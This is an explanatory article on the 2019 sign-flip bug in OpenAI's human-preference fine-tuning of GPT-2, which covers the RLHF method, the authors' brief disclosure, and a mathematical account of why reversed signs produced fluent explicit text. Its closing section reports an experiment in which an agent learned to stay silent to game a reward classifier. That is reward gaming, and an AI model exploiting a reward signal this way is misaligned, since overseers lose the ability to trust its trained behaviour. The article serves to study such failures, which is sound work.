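# The 2019 GPT-2 Sign-Flip Bug in OpenAI's Human Preference Fine-Tuning

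## How OpenAI trained GPT-2 on human preferences in 2019

The GPT-2 sign-flip bug was a programming error in a 2019 OpenAI research project that used human judgments to change how GPT-2, a language model, wrote. A rewrite of the code reversed the sign of the score that training was meant to raise. As a result, a model that should have continued stories cheerfully wrote sexually explicit text instead.

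A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. OpenAI introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in the post *Better language models and their implications*. The company had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of Internet text. Fearing malicious uses, OpenAI withheld the full model and released progressively larger versions over the following months. The August version had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and the preference project used a model of that size.

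Next-word training produces plausible text, but that text may not meet the standards a user cares about, and nobody can write down a formula for many of those standards. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an attempt to train GPT-2 to meet such standards by asking people for their judgments. It was written by eight OpenAI researchers, Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. Earlier researchers had often trained on automatic scores such as ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Ziegler and colleagues were interested in tasks where a programmed score is a poor proxy for the real goal.

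The method was first used in robotics simulations and Atari games. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which Christiano, Brown and Amodei co-wrote, a person compared short stretches of an agent's behavior, and the agent trained on a reward inferred from those choices. The team now wanted to apply the method to language for safety reasons. OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), described the aim as bringing safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans". Several team members were working on two proposals, amplification (a person answers hard questions with the help of AI systems) and debate (AI systems argue in front of a human judge), that need models able to discuss reasons in ordinary language. Training on human preferences in this way is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's *Reinforcement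 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as one part of the "post-training" that developers of leading models now apply after the initial next-word training.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the method on four tasks. In two, the model continued a passage of fiction, either in a positive and happy way (the sentiment task) or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read". The bug occurred in the sentiment task, so this section describes that task step by step.

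### What the labelers saw

Before using any human feedback, the team trained GPT-2 further on BookCorpus, a collection of about 11,000 free novels that other researchers had gathered from the self-publishing site Smashwords. The team kept a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference model, written ρ, to preserve how the model wrote at the start. A second, initially identical copy became the policy, written π, which is the model that training changes.

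In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) examined the original BookCorpus files and found that 26.1% of the books were romance, a larger share than on Smashwords as a whole. One novel they describe opens with a warning about explicit sexual content, and they warned that a model trained on many such books could easily produce pornographic text. They also found that 984,028 sentences, about 1.3% of the corpus, contained a word from a standard list of obscenities. This measure is crude because it counts mild oaths and pornographic lines alike, but a random sample of the sentences included both. Bandy and Vincent did not determine how many of the books were sexually explicit, and they could not be sure that their files matched the ones language-model developers had used. Still, it is fair to infer that the reference model's training data included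 some sexually explicit fiction.

In each round of the sentiment task, the program picked an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus that started and ended at a period. The model then generated four separate continuations of 24 tokens each. To make the snippets easier to judge, the team kept only continuations with a period between the 16th and 24th tokens and cut the text off there. A freelance labeler supplied by Scale AI, a data-labeling company, then read the excerpt and the four continuations and picked the best one.

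Labelers chose among four continuations of each excerpt, which made better use of the time spent reading it. Ziegler and colleagues had tried grades from 1 to 10 in an earlier version, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their grades drifted as the policy's writing changed. Synthetic tests suggested that comparisons carried almost as much information as grades.

The labelers worked from short written instructions and a set of example comparisons that the authors had labeled themselves. The instructions differed by task:

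| Task | What the labeler should pick | What counts against a text |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | The most positive and happy continuation, considering the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood that events imply | Sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content |
| Descriptiveness | The most vividly descriptive continuation, by the quantity and vividness of physical detail | Nothing specific, though details about abstract facts earn no credit |
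| TL;DR summaries | A useful summary that states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own | Information that is absent from the post |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | The same as for TL;DR | Information that is absent from the article, or quotations that are not verbatim |

Only the sentiment instructions mention sexual content. They told labelers to treat it, and anything else offensive, as "strongly negative" and to avoid choosing it "even if it expresses a positive attitude". Ziegler and colleagues did not explain the rule, but it was probably added because erotic scenes in romance novels are often happy, and labelers following the instructions literally might otherwise have picked them.

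The rule against explicit text combined explicitness and sentiment in a single judgment. Labelers answered only with a number from 0 to 3 naming the continuation they chose, and had no separate way to mark one as obscene. When they rejected a continuation, the data did not show whether it was explicit or just miserable. The rule could affect a label only when at least one of the four continuations was explicit.

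The labels were also noisy. On the sentiment task, two labelers shown the same four continuations agreed on the best one 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Two of the authors agreed with each other 62% of the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from the task itself and some from the labeling.

### From choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model toward outputs that score well, and it needs millions of scores, more than people can supply at a reasonable price. The team therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the labelers' choices, and used it to score the outputs.

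The reward model, written r, takes an excerpt x and a continuation y and outputs one number, r(x, y). It began as a copy of the reference model, since judging prose takes some command of language, with a new final layer that produces the number. Training it means adjusting its parameters to lower the following loss, an average over the set S of labeled comparisons, where b is the index of the continuation that the labeler picked:

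$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\ldots,\,y_3,\,b)\sim S}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

The fraction is a softmax, a standard way of turning scores into probabilities. It gives the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's choice. If all four continuations score 0, that probability is one in four and the loss is about 1.39. If the chosen one scores 2 and the others stay at 0, the probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34. Lowering the loss therefore raises the scores of chosen continuations and lowers the scores of rejected ones. Lower is better because of the minus sign at the front, which Ziegler and colleagues left out of their printed formula. The two-option version that Lambert gives as the standard loss today includes it.

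This loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so the raw scores have no natural zero or unit. The team fixed both by rescaling the reward model so that its scores had mean 0 and variance 1 on continuations written by the reference model. *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI software, reconstructs OpenAI's published code and describes the procedure. The code has the reference model write a batch of continuations, measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores, and from then on replaces each score r with (r − μ)/σ. It does this both before and after training the reward model.

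After normalization, a continuation that scores 0 is about as good as what GPT-2 wrote on average before any feedback, by the reward model's estimate of the labelers' taste. A continuation that scores +2 is two standard deviations happier by the same estimate, and one that scores −2 is two standard deviations less happy. During policy training, continuations that lacked a period in the right place received a fixed reward of −1, one standard deviation below the starting average.

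### Training the policy

If the policy trained on r alone, it would drift toward whatever text the reward model happens to score highest, sensible or not. The team saw what that looks like in a side experiment with an automatic sentiment score, where training without any restraint produced strings of cheerful words with no grammar. Their remedy was a second term. The reward that the policy actually received for writing y after x was

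$$R(x,y) \;=\; r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\ln\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The first term is the reward model's score, which pushes the policy toward text that labelers would choose. In the second term, ln is the natural logarithm, and π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the continuation. Their ratio measures how much training has changed the continuation's probability. If training has made the continuation more likely, the logarithm is positive and the term lowers the reward; if less likely, the logarithm is negative and the term raises the reward slightly. The weight β sets how much the second term counts relative to the first. With β at 0.1, the fixed value the team used for news summaries, a continuation ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.23 of reward, about a quarter of a standard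 deviation on the reward model's scale.

The average logarithm of that ratio over the text the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The second term is therefore called the KL penalty. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats.

Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty for three purposes. It keeps the policy's output varied, because a policy that always wrote the same few sentences would incur a large penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores can be trusted. In the two style tasks, it also helps define the task. The labelers judged the mood or vividness of a continuation, and the team relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy close to the reference model.

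Runs with the same penalty strength β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the team therefore set a target KL divergence and adjusted β automatically, raising it when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when it was below. The target was 6 nats for descriptiveness and 10 for sentiment. At 10 nats, a typical continuation from the tuned policy is about 22,000 times more likely under that policy than under the reference model. Over 24 tokens, this is a factor of about 1.5 per token, enough to markedly change the mood of otherwise ordinary prose.

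OpenAI updated the policy with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round, the policy wrote continuations for a batch of 1,024 excerpts, and the program computed R for each continuation. PPO then adjusted the policy's parameters to make tokens more likely if they led to a better reward than expected and less likely if they led to a worse one. An extra output on the policy network predicted the expected reward. PPO also limits how far a single round can shift the probabilities, so that one unusual batch doesn't change the model too much.

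An episode is one excerpt and its continuation, and PPO ran for 2 million episodes, or a little under 2,000 batches. A reward model trained on 5,000 human comparisons therefore scored 400 continuations for every comparison, and no human read most of the continuations.

### Collecting labels before or during training

The simplest approach is to have labelers judge only samples from the reference model, collecting all the labels before the policy starts to change. The reward model then stays fixed throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues called this offline data collection. Its weakness is that by the end of training, the policy has changed enough that the reward model is scoring text unlike the samples it was trained on, and its scores may no longer match what a labeler would choose.

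In online data collection, labelers also judge the current policy's output while it trains. The team trained a reward model before the first episode and retrained it 19 more times during policy training, each time from the starting point and on all the labels so far. This keeps the reward model up to date but makes the system much more complicated, because labeling, reward-model training and policy training alternate, and a bug in any one of them would break the whole system. According to OpenAI, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the policy generated the sample, and this short turnaround made it hard to check the labelers' work.

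Labelers preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's in roughly two comparisons out of three. On the sentiment task, they were evenly split between the two models. The team's tentative explanation for the even split was that the style tasks needed very little data.

### The intended result

Successful training on the sentiment task took little human effort. After the model was trained on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its continuations to the untuned model's 88% of the time, based on the majority vote of three labelers on each of 1,024 excerpts that the model had not trained on. Four times as many comparisons brought no improvement. Labelers also preferred the model 77% of the time to one that the team had trained using an automatic classifier of Amazon product reviews, so the model had learned something about happy fiction from the human choices that the classifier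 missed.

Tuning visibly changed the model's writing. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a senior constable is studying some papers. In the untuned model's continuations, the visitors introduced themselves or asked for an officer. In all three published continuations from the tuned model, the constable smiled, and in one his eyes twinkled.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" notes that the judges behind the 88% figure came from the same pool of labelers whose choices had trained the reward model. The figure therefore shows that the policy had learned to please those labelers, but not that their choices captured what the researchers wanted. On the summarizing tasks, the labelers' choices differed from the researchers' own judgments. After 60,000 comparisons, the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labelers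 preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news. The researchers thought the reference summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better, and they suspected that labelers in a hurry had been picking whichever summary copied.

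## What the authors disclosed about the bug

Ziegler and colleagues reported the bug near the end of their paper, as the last of four lessons. The other three were that online data collection was difficult, that an attempt to combine the reward model and the policy in one network failed, and that the labeling tasks were ambiguous. They described the bug in one paragraph of about 140 words, under the heading "Bugs can optimize for bad behavior", and did not mention it in the abstract or the conclusion.

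Ziegler and colleagues posted the paper on 18 September 2019 and revised it on 8 January 2020. OpenAI's announcement, published on 19 September 2019, lists the same eight authors and has a nearly identical paragraph under the same heading, so the two count as one source. The paragraph in the revised paper differs from the one in the announcement in two places, both in the description of what the model wrote.

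### The seven sentences

Ziegler and colleagues reported that one of their refactors (rewrites meant to leave a program's behavior unchanged) reversed the sign of the reward. They used "reward" for both the reward model's score r and the full quantity R, which also includes the KL penalty, and did not specify which one changed sign.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* states that a reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. The paper includes no equation or code to show how one bug reversed both.

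The authors said that such a bug normally leaves a useless model, but they gave no example. Their claim matches the experience of one participant in a 2020 forum thread, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether a similar error could be disastrous in a far more capable system. The participant had trained systems on a reversed objective many times and said that the systems had simply failed to learn.

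The two versions first differ in the third sentence, which describes the resulting model. Both state that the model optimized for negative sentiment, but the paper adds "while still regularizing towards natural language" and the announcement adds "while preserving natural language". The paper's phrase means that training kept pulling the model toward ordinary prose, though the model could still have written badly. The announcement more directly states that the text was fluent, because its phrase describes the result.

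The authors explained that their instructions had told people to give "very low ratings" to sexually explicit continuations, and that the model "quickly learned" to write nothing else. They did not report how many episodes this took, which could have been a few thousand or several hundred thousand. Since they slept through the training, they must have worked out the speed afterwards from samples or measurements that the program had saved. They also did not report how many continuations they had read before concluding that all of them were explicit.

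Only the paper adds that this happened "regardless of how innocuous the starting point was". The starting point was most likely the excerpt the model had to continue, so the model turned even harmless scenes into explicit ones. The training novels included some explicit fiction, but the model was therefore not just continuing excerpts that were already heading that way. If the run used the same continuation length as the published experiments, the model had 24 tokens, or roughly eighteen words, to make a harmless scene explicit.

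The authors called the bug remarkable because it produced "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Explicit text was certainly bad by the labelers' instructions, but "maximally" is probably just emphasis, since the authors published no reward scores for the faulty model. In a separate test with a known reward, they found that policies trained on 2 million continuations still scored well below the best possible at the same distance from the reference model.

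The authors wrote that they were asleep during training, so the problem was noticed only once training had finished. They did not say who found it or how. Their account conflicts with that of a participant in the 2020 thread, who wrote that OpenAI had turned the system off. The authors closed by suggesting that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have let a labeler halt the training.

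### Which task the model was training on

The authors did not say which task the bug affected, but it was almost certainly the sentiment task with human labelers. They wrote that the model had optimized for negative sentiment, and of their four sets of instructions, only the sentiment set mentions explicit content.

The authors' explanation of the explicit text depends on human judgments. In the team's tests with an automatic sentiment score, a reversed sign would also have produced negative text. But no one was following written instructions in those tests, so a rule against explicit content could not have affected the result.

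The phrase "very low ratings" does not match the published design, so it is unclear which version of the sentiment task the model was training on. In the published design, labelers only picked the best of four continuations, so they could decline to pick an explicit one but could not give it a low rating.

The phrase "very low ratings" does fit the team's earlier system, in which labelers graded text from 1 to 10. If the faulty run dates from that period, the phrase is literally accurate, because the instructions would have told labelers to score explicit text near 1. The authors did not publish the instructions for that version, so nobody outside the team can check.

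"Give it a very low rating" may also just be a loose way of saying "do not choose it". Elsewhere in the paper, the authors described people as "rating" continuations when they were choosing among four. They wrote, for instance, that three humans had rated each four-way comparison in the final evaluation, so they could easily have used "rating" loosely here too. But in discussing ambiguous tasks, they wrote of asking a person "to rate or compare summaries", which treats rating and comparing as different things. The evidence doesn't settle the matter, though the looser reading requires no assumption about unpublished instructions.

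Whether labelers scored each continuation from 1 to 10 or chose the best of four would affect how their disapproval reached the reward model. With scores, a labeler could give explicit text a 1 and a merely gloomy passage a 3, directly recording which was worse. With choices, the reward model had to infer this from how often each kind of text lost. Once the policy wrote only explicit text, a labeler comparing four of its continuations would have had to pick one anyway, which would show that it was the least bad but not that all four were unacceptable. In online training, some comparisons set two continuations from the policy against two from the reference model, and in those a labeler could still have rejected the explicit pair.

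### What the authors never published

The paragraph leaves out most of what an engineer would expect in an incident report. Published evidence narrows down some of the missing facts:

| Missing fact | Closest published evidence |
|---|---|
| Date of the run | Before 19 September 2019, when OpenAI described it |
| Length of the run | The authors slept through it; the main experiments ran for 2 million episodes |
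| Size of the model | 774 million parameters in the main experiments, 124 million in the tests with an automatic sentiment score |
| Whether labelers were judging the policy's output during training | The suggestion that a labeler could have stopped the run |
| The code change | A refactor reversed two signs |
| Who made the change | "One of our code refactors", with no name |
| A sample of the output | None, although the authors printed gibberish from runs without a KL penalty |
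| Cost in computing, labeling and lost time | None |

The authors also did not describe the fix, or report whether they reused any labels from the faulty run in later training.

The most important of these gaps is the labelers' role, because it determines whether anyone was reading the explicit text as the model produced it. The closing suggestion about the Andon cord makes most sense if data collection was online, with labelers seeing the current policy's output during the run. In offline collection, their work would have ended before the policy began to change, so they would have had no reason to stop anything.

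Two other remarks by Ziegler and colleagues support the same conclusion. They at first believed online collection would be crucial, so they required a fast turnaround even for the labels in their offline experiments. They also reported that grades on the 1-to-10 scale drifted as the policy changed, so labelers using that scale must have been reading the policy's output while it trained. If "very low ratings" refers to that scale, the run was probably online. If it refers to the later design, the run could have been online or offline, since the team trained sentiment models both ways.

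The published labeling figures give a rough idea of how long labeling could have taken. In online training, the program requested labels about 1,000 ahead of the number it needed, and they usually came back in 30 minutes. At that rate, labelers could have supplied around 2,000 comparisons an hour and finished the 5,000 used in the main sentiment experiment in about two and a half hours, so labeling alone would not have kept such a run from finishing overnight. The computing time is unknown, and the faulty run may have used a different number of labels.

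The size of the model is also uncertain. The larger model is more likely, because the main experiments on human judgments used it. But the authors did not identify the faulty run as one of the experiments they reported, and developers often test new code on a small model first.

### Later statements by the authors

Two of the authors gave long interviews in 2022 to Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, but neither man mentioned the bug and Filan did not ask about it.

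In *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving recalled that at OpenAI he, Christiano and Amodei had begun with thought experiments and small mathematical models before turning to language. He said the early work had focused on summarizing because it seemed self-contained, since a summary depends on the article. He later found that good summaries draw on outside knowledge, for example to explain jargon or convert currencies.

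Ziegler did not mention the 2019 bug in his interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, but he did discuss a mistake from a later project. By then he was working at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, on a system for continuing stories without introducing new injuries. The team had sorted its collection of fan fiction alphabetically before taking the first part, so the model learned mostly from stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Ziegler called it a random mistake from very early in the project, and said the team had kept the faulty data because correcting it would have been troublesome. He was evidently willing to discuss such errors in public, so he probably didn't bring up the 2019 bug only because the conversation was about a different project.

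Searches for Ziegler, Stiennon and Amodei turn up no later comments from them about the bug. Similar searches for Christiano, Wu, Brown or Radford might still turn up something.

People who retold the story also had little more than the original paragraph to work from. The pseudonymous writers Jai and Writer (2024) said in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, the script of an animated video, that OpenAI had never revealed the exact details. They suggested that someone may have deleted a single minus sign, a guess they described as plausible.

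## Why two reversed signs gave fluent explicit text

A sign error explains why the 2019 run trained toward the wrong goal, but not why its prose stayed fluent, since a policy that trains toward a wrong goal usually stops writing prose. Ziegler and colleagues published the formula for the policy's reward, so anyone can change its signs and work out what the policy would have learned to write. Only one of the four possible sign combinations leads to fluent text that labelers would have rejected.

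### Four combinations of signs

Averaged over everything the policy writes, the intended reward is the average score r minus β times the KL divergence, and training raises that average. The score and the penalty can each have the right sign or the wrong one:

| Score r | KL penalty | What training raises | Text to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | As intended | r − β·KL | Fluent and cheerful |
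| Reversed | Reversed | −r + β·KL | Gibberish |
| Reversed | As intended | −r − β·KL | Fluent, of the kind labelers rejected |
| As intended | Reversed | r + β·KL | Gibberish |

A reversed penalty gives gibberish because it rewards the policy for writing text that is improbable under the reference model, and there is a great deal of such text. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257 to the 24th power possible continuations of 24 tokens. Their average probability under the reference model is 1 divided by that number, which has a natural logarithm of about −260. At least one continuation is no more probable than the average, and a policy that always wrote it would be at least 260 nats from the reference model. With β at 0.1, the reversed penalty would add at least 26 to that policy's reward, while the scores of the reference model's own text have a standard deviation of 1.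 No difference in mood could outweigh that, whichever sign the score had.

The automatic adjustment of β, by up to 2% per step, would have made things worse. Once the reversed penalty had moved the policy past the target, the program would have raised β, which would have increased the bonus for moving further away. At 2% per step, β doubles every 35 steps.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes the case in the third row of the table, where the policy gets more reward for text that the reward model scores low and still loses reward for drifting away from ordinary fiction.

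### What the authors may have meant

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" describes two reversals, but the third row seems to need only one. According to the paper, the bug reversed the reward and "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". If "reward" meant the reward model's score r, and each term changed sign once, the program would have trained on −r + β·KL, and the output would have been gibberish.

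That meaning also contradicts their remark that reversing the reward "would usually produce incoherent text", because reversing r alone would leave the penalty working and the text would stay fluent.

Both statements make sense if "reward" meant R, the whole quantity that the policy received. Reversing R turns r − β·KL into −r + β·KL, which does produce incoherent text, just as the authors wrote. Now suppose the bug had also reversed the penalty inside R. The inner quantity would have been r + β·KL, and reversing the whole of it gives

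$$-\left(r + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\right) \;=\; -r - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The penalty probably changed sign twice, which restored its original sign, while the score changed sign only once. This is the only reading under which all the authors' statements are true.

It is less clear how one refactor could reverse both signs. The penalty and the total may have shared code, such as a subtraction function, so that one error affected both. An animated video about the incident popularized this explanation.

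A conversion from rewards to costs could have had the same effect. Much machine-learning software minimizes a cost, so a programmer may need to turn a reward into a cost by reversing every sign in it. The correct cost here is −r + β·KL. A programmer who reversed the sign of the penalty but forgot to reverse the sign of the score would have written r + β·KL, and minimizing that is the same as maximizing −r − β·KL. Compared with the old code, the program would now minimize the total instead of maximizing it, and the penalty in the total would have the opposite sign. That single missing minus sign would account for everything the authors reported.

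It is also possible that only the score changed sign and the authors described the bug loosely. A reward model trained to give low scores to the labelers' choices could have rewarded the policy for text the labelers rejected, even with the KL penalty working normally. This would explain the text that came out, but not the remark about the KL penalty.

The adjustment of β gives weak evidence about where the error was. If the refactor had reversed the sign of the measured divergence, the program would have read every value as far below the target and cut β by 2% per step. After 100 steps, β would have fallen to 13% of its starting value, and the penalty would soon have been too weak to keep the text fluent. So if the faulty run adjusted β automatically, the error was probably in the line that combined the terms or in the sign of β, not in the measurement. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human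 Preferences" does not report whether the faulty run adjusted β.

No published source confirms any of these explanations. Under each of them, the program trained on −r − β·KL, and the rest of the analysis depends only on that.

### The optimal policy and its reverse

For this kind of objective, one can write down exactly which policy would earn the highest possible reward. Ziegler and colleagues gave the formula for their tests with an automatic sentiment score, and Lambert derives it in a few lines. For a given excerpt x, define a new distribution over continuations by multiplying each probability under the reference model by a factor that depends on the score:

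$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here Z(x) is the sum of ρ·exp(r/β) over all continuations, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition into the training objective and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho) \;=\; \beta \ln Z \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{opt}})$$

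The term β ln Z does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The right-hand side is therefore largest only when π equals π_opt, so maximizing the penalized reward amounts to imitating π_opt.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the formula as a case of updating beliefs. The reference model acts as the prior, or what one expects before seeing evidence, and exp(r/β) acts as the evidence. They also point out that raising the score with no penalty makes the distribution collapse, so the policy loses its original variety.

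Reversing the score only changes the sign in the exponent:

$$\pi_{\text{rev}}(y\mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{Z'(x)}\,\rho(y\mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The reference model appears in the same place in both formulas. A continuation with almost no probability under the reference model keeps almost none unless its score is extreme, so the reversed policy's English is as fluent as the intended policy's. The reversal changes which of the reference model's plausible continuations become more common.

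Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, treats the two policies as members of one family by replacing 1/β with a number λ that can be positive, zero or negative. At zero the policy is the reference model, positive values tilt it toward high-scoring text, and negative values tilt it away. Dymetman studied rewards that are either 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). With these rewards, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to valid outputs as λ goes to infinity, and the reference model restricted to invalid outputs as λ goes to negative infinity. If one treats a labeler's verdict as a plain yes or no, the faulty run moved GPT-2 toward the second limit, which is the ordinary novel-writing model restricted to text a labeler would reject.

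The same algebra shows why reversing both terms goes so badly. The objective becomes β·KL(π, π_opt) plus a constant, so training pushes the policy as far as possible from the one the researchers wanted. There are many ways to move away from that policy, and nearly all of them produce text that isn't English. The policy that maximizes this objective always writes the same string, the one with the highest value of −r − β ln ρ.

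### A worked example

To illustrate the strength of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the reference model writes only three kinds of continuation. Neutral text makes up 69% and gets a score of 0 from the reward model, cheerful text makes up 30% and scores +1, and explicit text makes up 1% and scores −4. Let β be 0.5, so that each point of score changes a continuation's relative probability by a factor of e² (about 7.4).

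| Kind of text | Share under ρ | Score r | Share under the intended optimum | Share under the reversed optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69% | 0 | 24% | 2.3% |
| Cheerful | 30% | +1 | 76% | 0.1% |
| Explicit | 1% | −4 | About 1 in 870,000 | 97.6% |

The intended column comes from multiplying 0.69 by 1, 0.30 by e² and 0.01 by e⁻⁸, then dividing each result by their sum, 2.91. The reversed column uses the same method with multipliers of 1, e⁻² and e⁸. Because e⁸ is 2,981, the 0.01 becomes 29.8, while the other two kinds together come to 0.73.

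In the intended run, training makes cheerful text about two and a half times as common, at a KL divergence of about 0.46 nats. In the reversed run, explicit text rises from 1% of continuations to nearly all of them, at about 4.4 nats. The divergence is almost ten times as large with the same β because the worst kind of text in the example scores four points below neutral, while the best scores only one point above. Any instruction that singles out a type of text as especially bad will tend to create this asymmetry.

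The reversed optimum is 41% explicit when β is 1 and 8% when β is 2. Explicit text becomes more likely than neutral text once β falls below about 0.94, because the four-point gap in scores then outweighs the 69-to-1 gap in probability.

Gibberish can be added to the example as a fourth kind of text. Suppose a piece of gibberish has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ under the reference model and a score of −10, far below that of explicit text. The reversed formula multiplies its probability by e²⁰, which raises it only to e⁻⁸⁰, so the policy would practically never write it. If the penalty were reversed as well, the same gibberish would get 10 for its score and 50 for its improbability, a total of 60, compared with 6.3 for explicit text.

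A trained policy only approximates the optimum. In the tests with an automatic score, Ziegler and colleagues found that longer training closed most of the gap that remained after 2 million continuations. The formula therefore shows the direction of training and the limit it could reach, but the faulty model may have stopped short of that limit.

### Why explicit text and not some other bad text

A policy rewarded for low scores could have written about funerals, beatings or despair, all of which are common in novels. According to the formula, the share of each kind of text in the output depends on its probability under the reference model and, exponentially, on its score.

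Explicit text probably scored lower than sad text because of the labelers' instructions. They were supposed to pick the happiest of four continuations, so a sad one could win if the other three were sadder. But they were supposed to reject an explicit one whatever its mood, unless all four were explicit or otherwise offensive.

The reward model's loss function determines how such a difference turns into scores. Suppose a continuation competes with three others that score 0. If labelers choose it 10% of the time, its score is about −1.1, and if they choose it 1% of the time, about −3.5, before the scores are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Now suppose gloomy text has the first score and makes up 20% of the reference model's writing, while explicit text has the second and makes up 1%. With β at 0.5, the reversed optimum contains six times as much explicit text as gloomy text. With β at 1,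 it contains nearly twice as much gloomy text as explicit text. Weakening the penalty can therefore shift the reversed optimum from mostly bad text to mostly the worst text.

The instructions covered other offensive content in the same words, so slurs should have scored about as badly as sex. When two kinds of text have equal scores, the formula keeps them in the same proportion as in the reference model. If the reference model wrote a hundred explicit passages for every one with slurs, so would the reversed policy. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" reports that the model wrote only explicit text, which suggests that such text was far more common in the reference model than other forbidden content, or that it scored even lower.

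The model might also have been rewarded for unfinished sentences, which normally received a fixed reward of −1. If the sign error also applied to that rule, each one would have earned +1, more than neutral or mildly sad text but less than explicit text with an original score of −4, which would have earned +4.

### How much a divergence of 10 nats allows

The KL penalty is often described as what keeps a tuned model close to its starting point, and as of 2026 Lambert calls it the most popular way of doing so. It depends on changes in probability, regardless of content, so it did not keep GPT-2 away from obscenity. The size of the penalty for explicit text depends on how unlikely that text was to begin with.

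Suppose that a set of continuations has a total probability p under the reference model, and that the policy should write only texts from that set. Dymetman proves that the policy closest to the reference model keeps the relative probabilities inside the set and drops everything else. Each text in the set then becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the KL divergence, which training penalizes, is ln(1/p). This is 4.6 nats for a set with a probability of 1%, 6.9 for one in a thousand, and 9.2 for one in ten thousand.

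At the published target of 10 nats, a policy can write exclusively from any set of texts that the reference model produces more often than about once in 22,000 tries. It can write from rarer sets only part of the time. By Dymetman's formula for mixtures, it can write from a set with a probability of one in a million up to about 76% of the time.

If explicit text was common, the policy could write only explicit text without reaching the target. At a probability of 1%, for example, this would use 4.6 of the 10 nats. The program would then have lowered β until the policy used the other 5.4, and the most efficient way to gain reward with them is to keep only the worst-scoring explicit continuations, roughly the bottom one in 220. A run with this target would therefore have moved past ordinary love scenes toward whatever the reward model scored lowest.

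The KL target also helps explain how the model could turn innocent scenes explicit, as the authors reported. The KL divergence is averaged over excerpts, so a low value on some can offset a high value on others. Explicit continuations are much more likely after a bedroom scene than after a council meeting. If half the excerpts gave explicit text a probability of 1% and the other half gave it one in a million, the average divergence would be 9.2 nats, still within the target.

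Within a single continuation, most of the penalty probably came from the first few words. A language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so once an explicit scene has begun, the reference model also gives more explicit text a high probability. If the opening words added 7 nats and each of the other 23 tokens added 0.1, the total would be 9.3.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) observed this pattern in an experiment reported in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student, using Mixtral, an openly available language model, as both the student and the reference model. The agent earned more reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1. The researchers set a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats on the divergence over a whole 256-token conversation,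 instead of using a penalty.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either and the empty replies kept earning reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which the reference model assigned a high probability to continued silence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget to make the same switch and succeeded some of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would contain a teacher who repeatedly said nothing to a student. They advised developers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token, since in their tests longer conversations with the same budget showed at least as much of the odd behavior.

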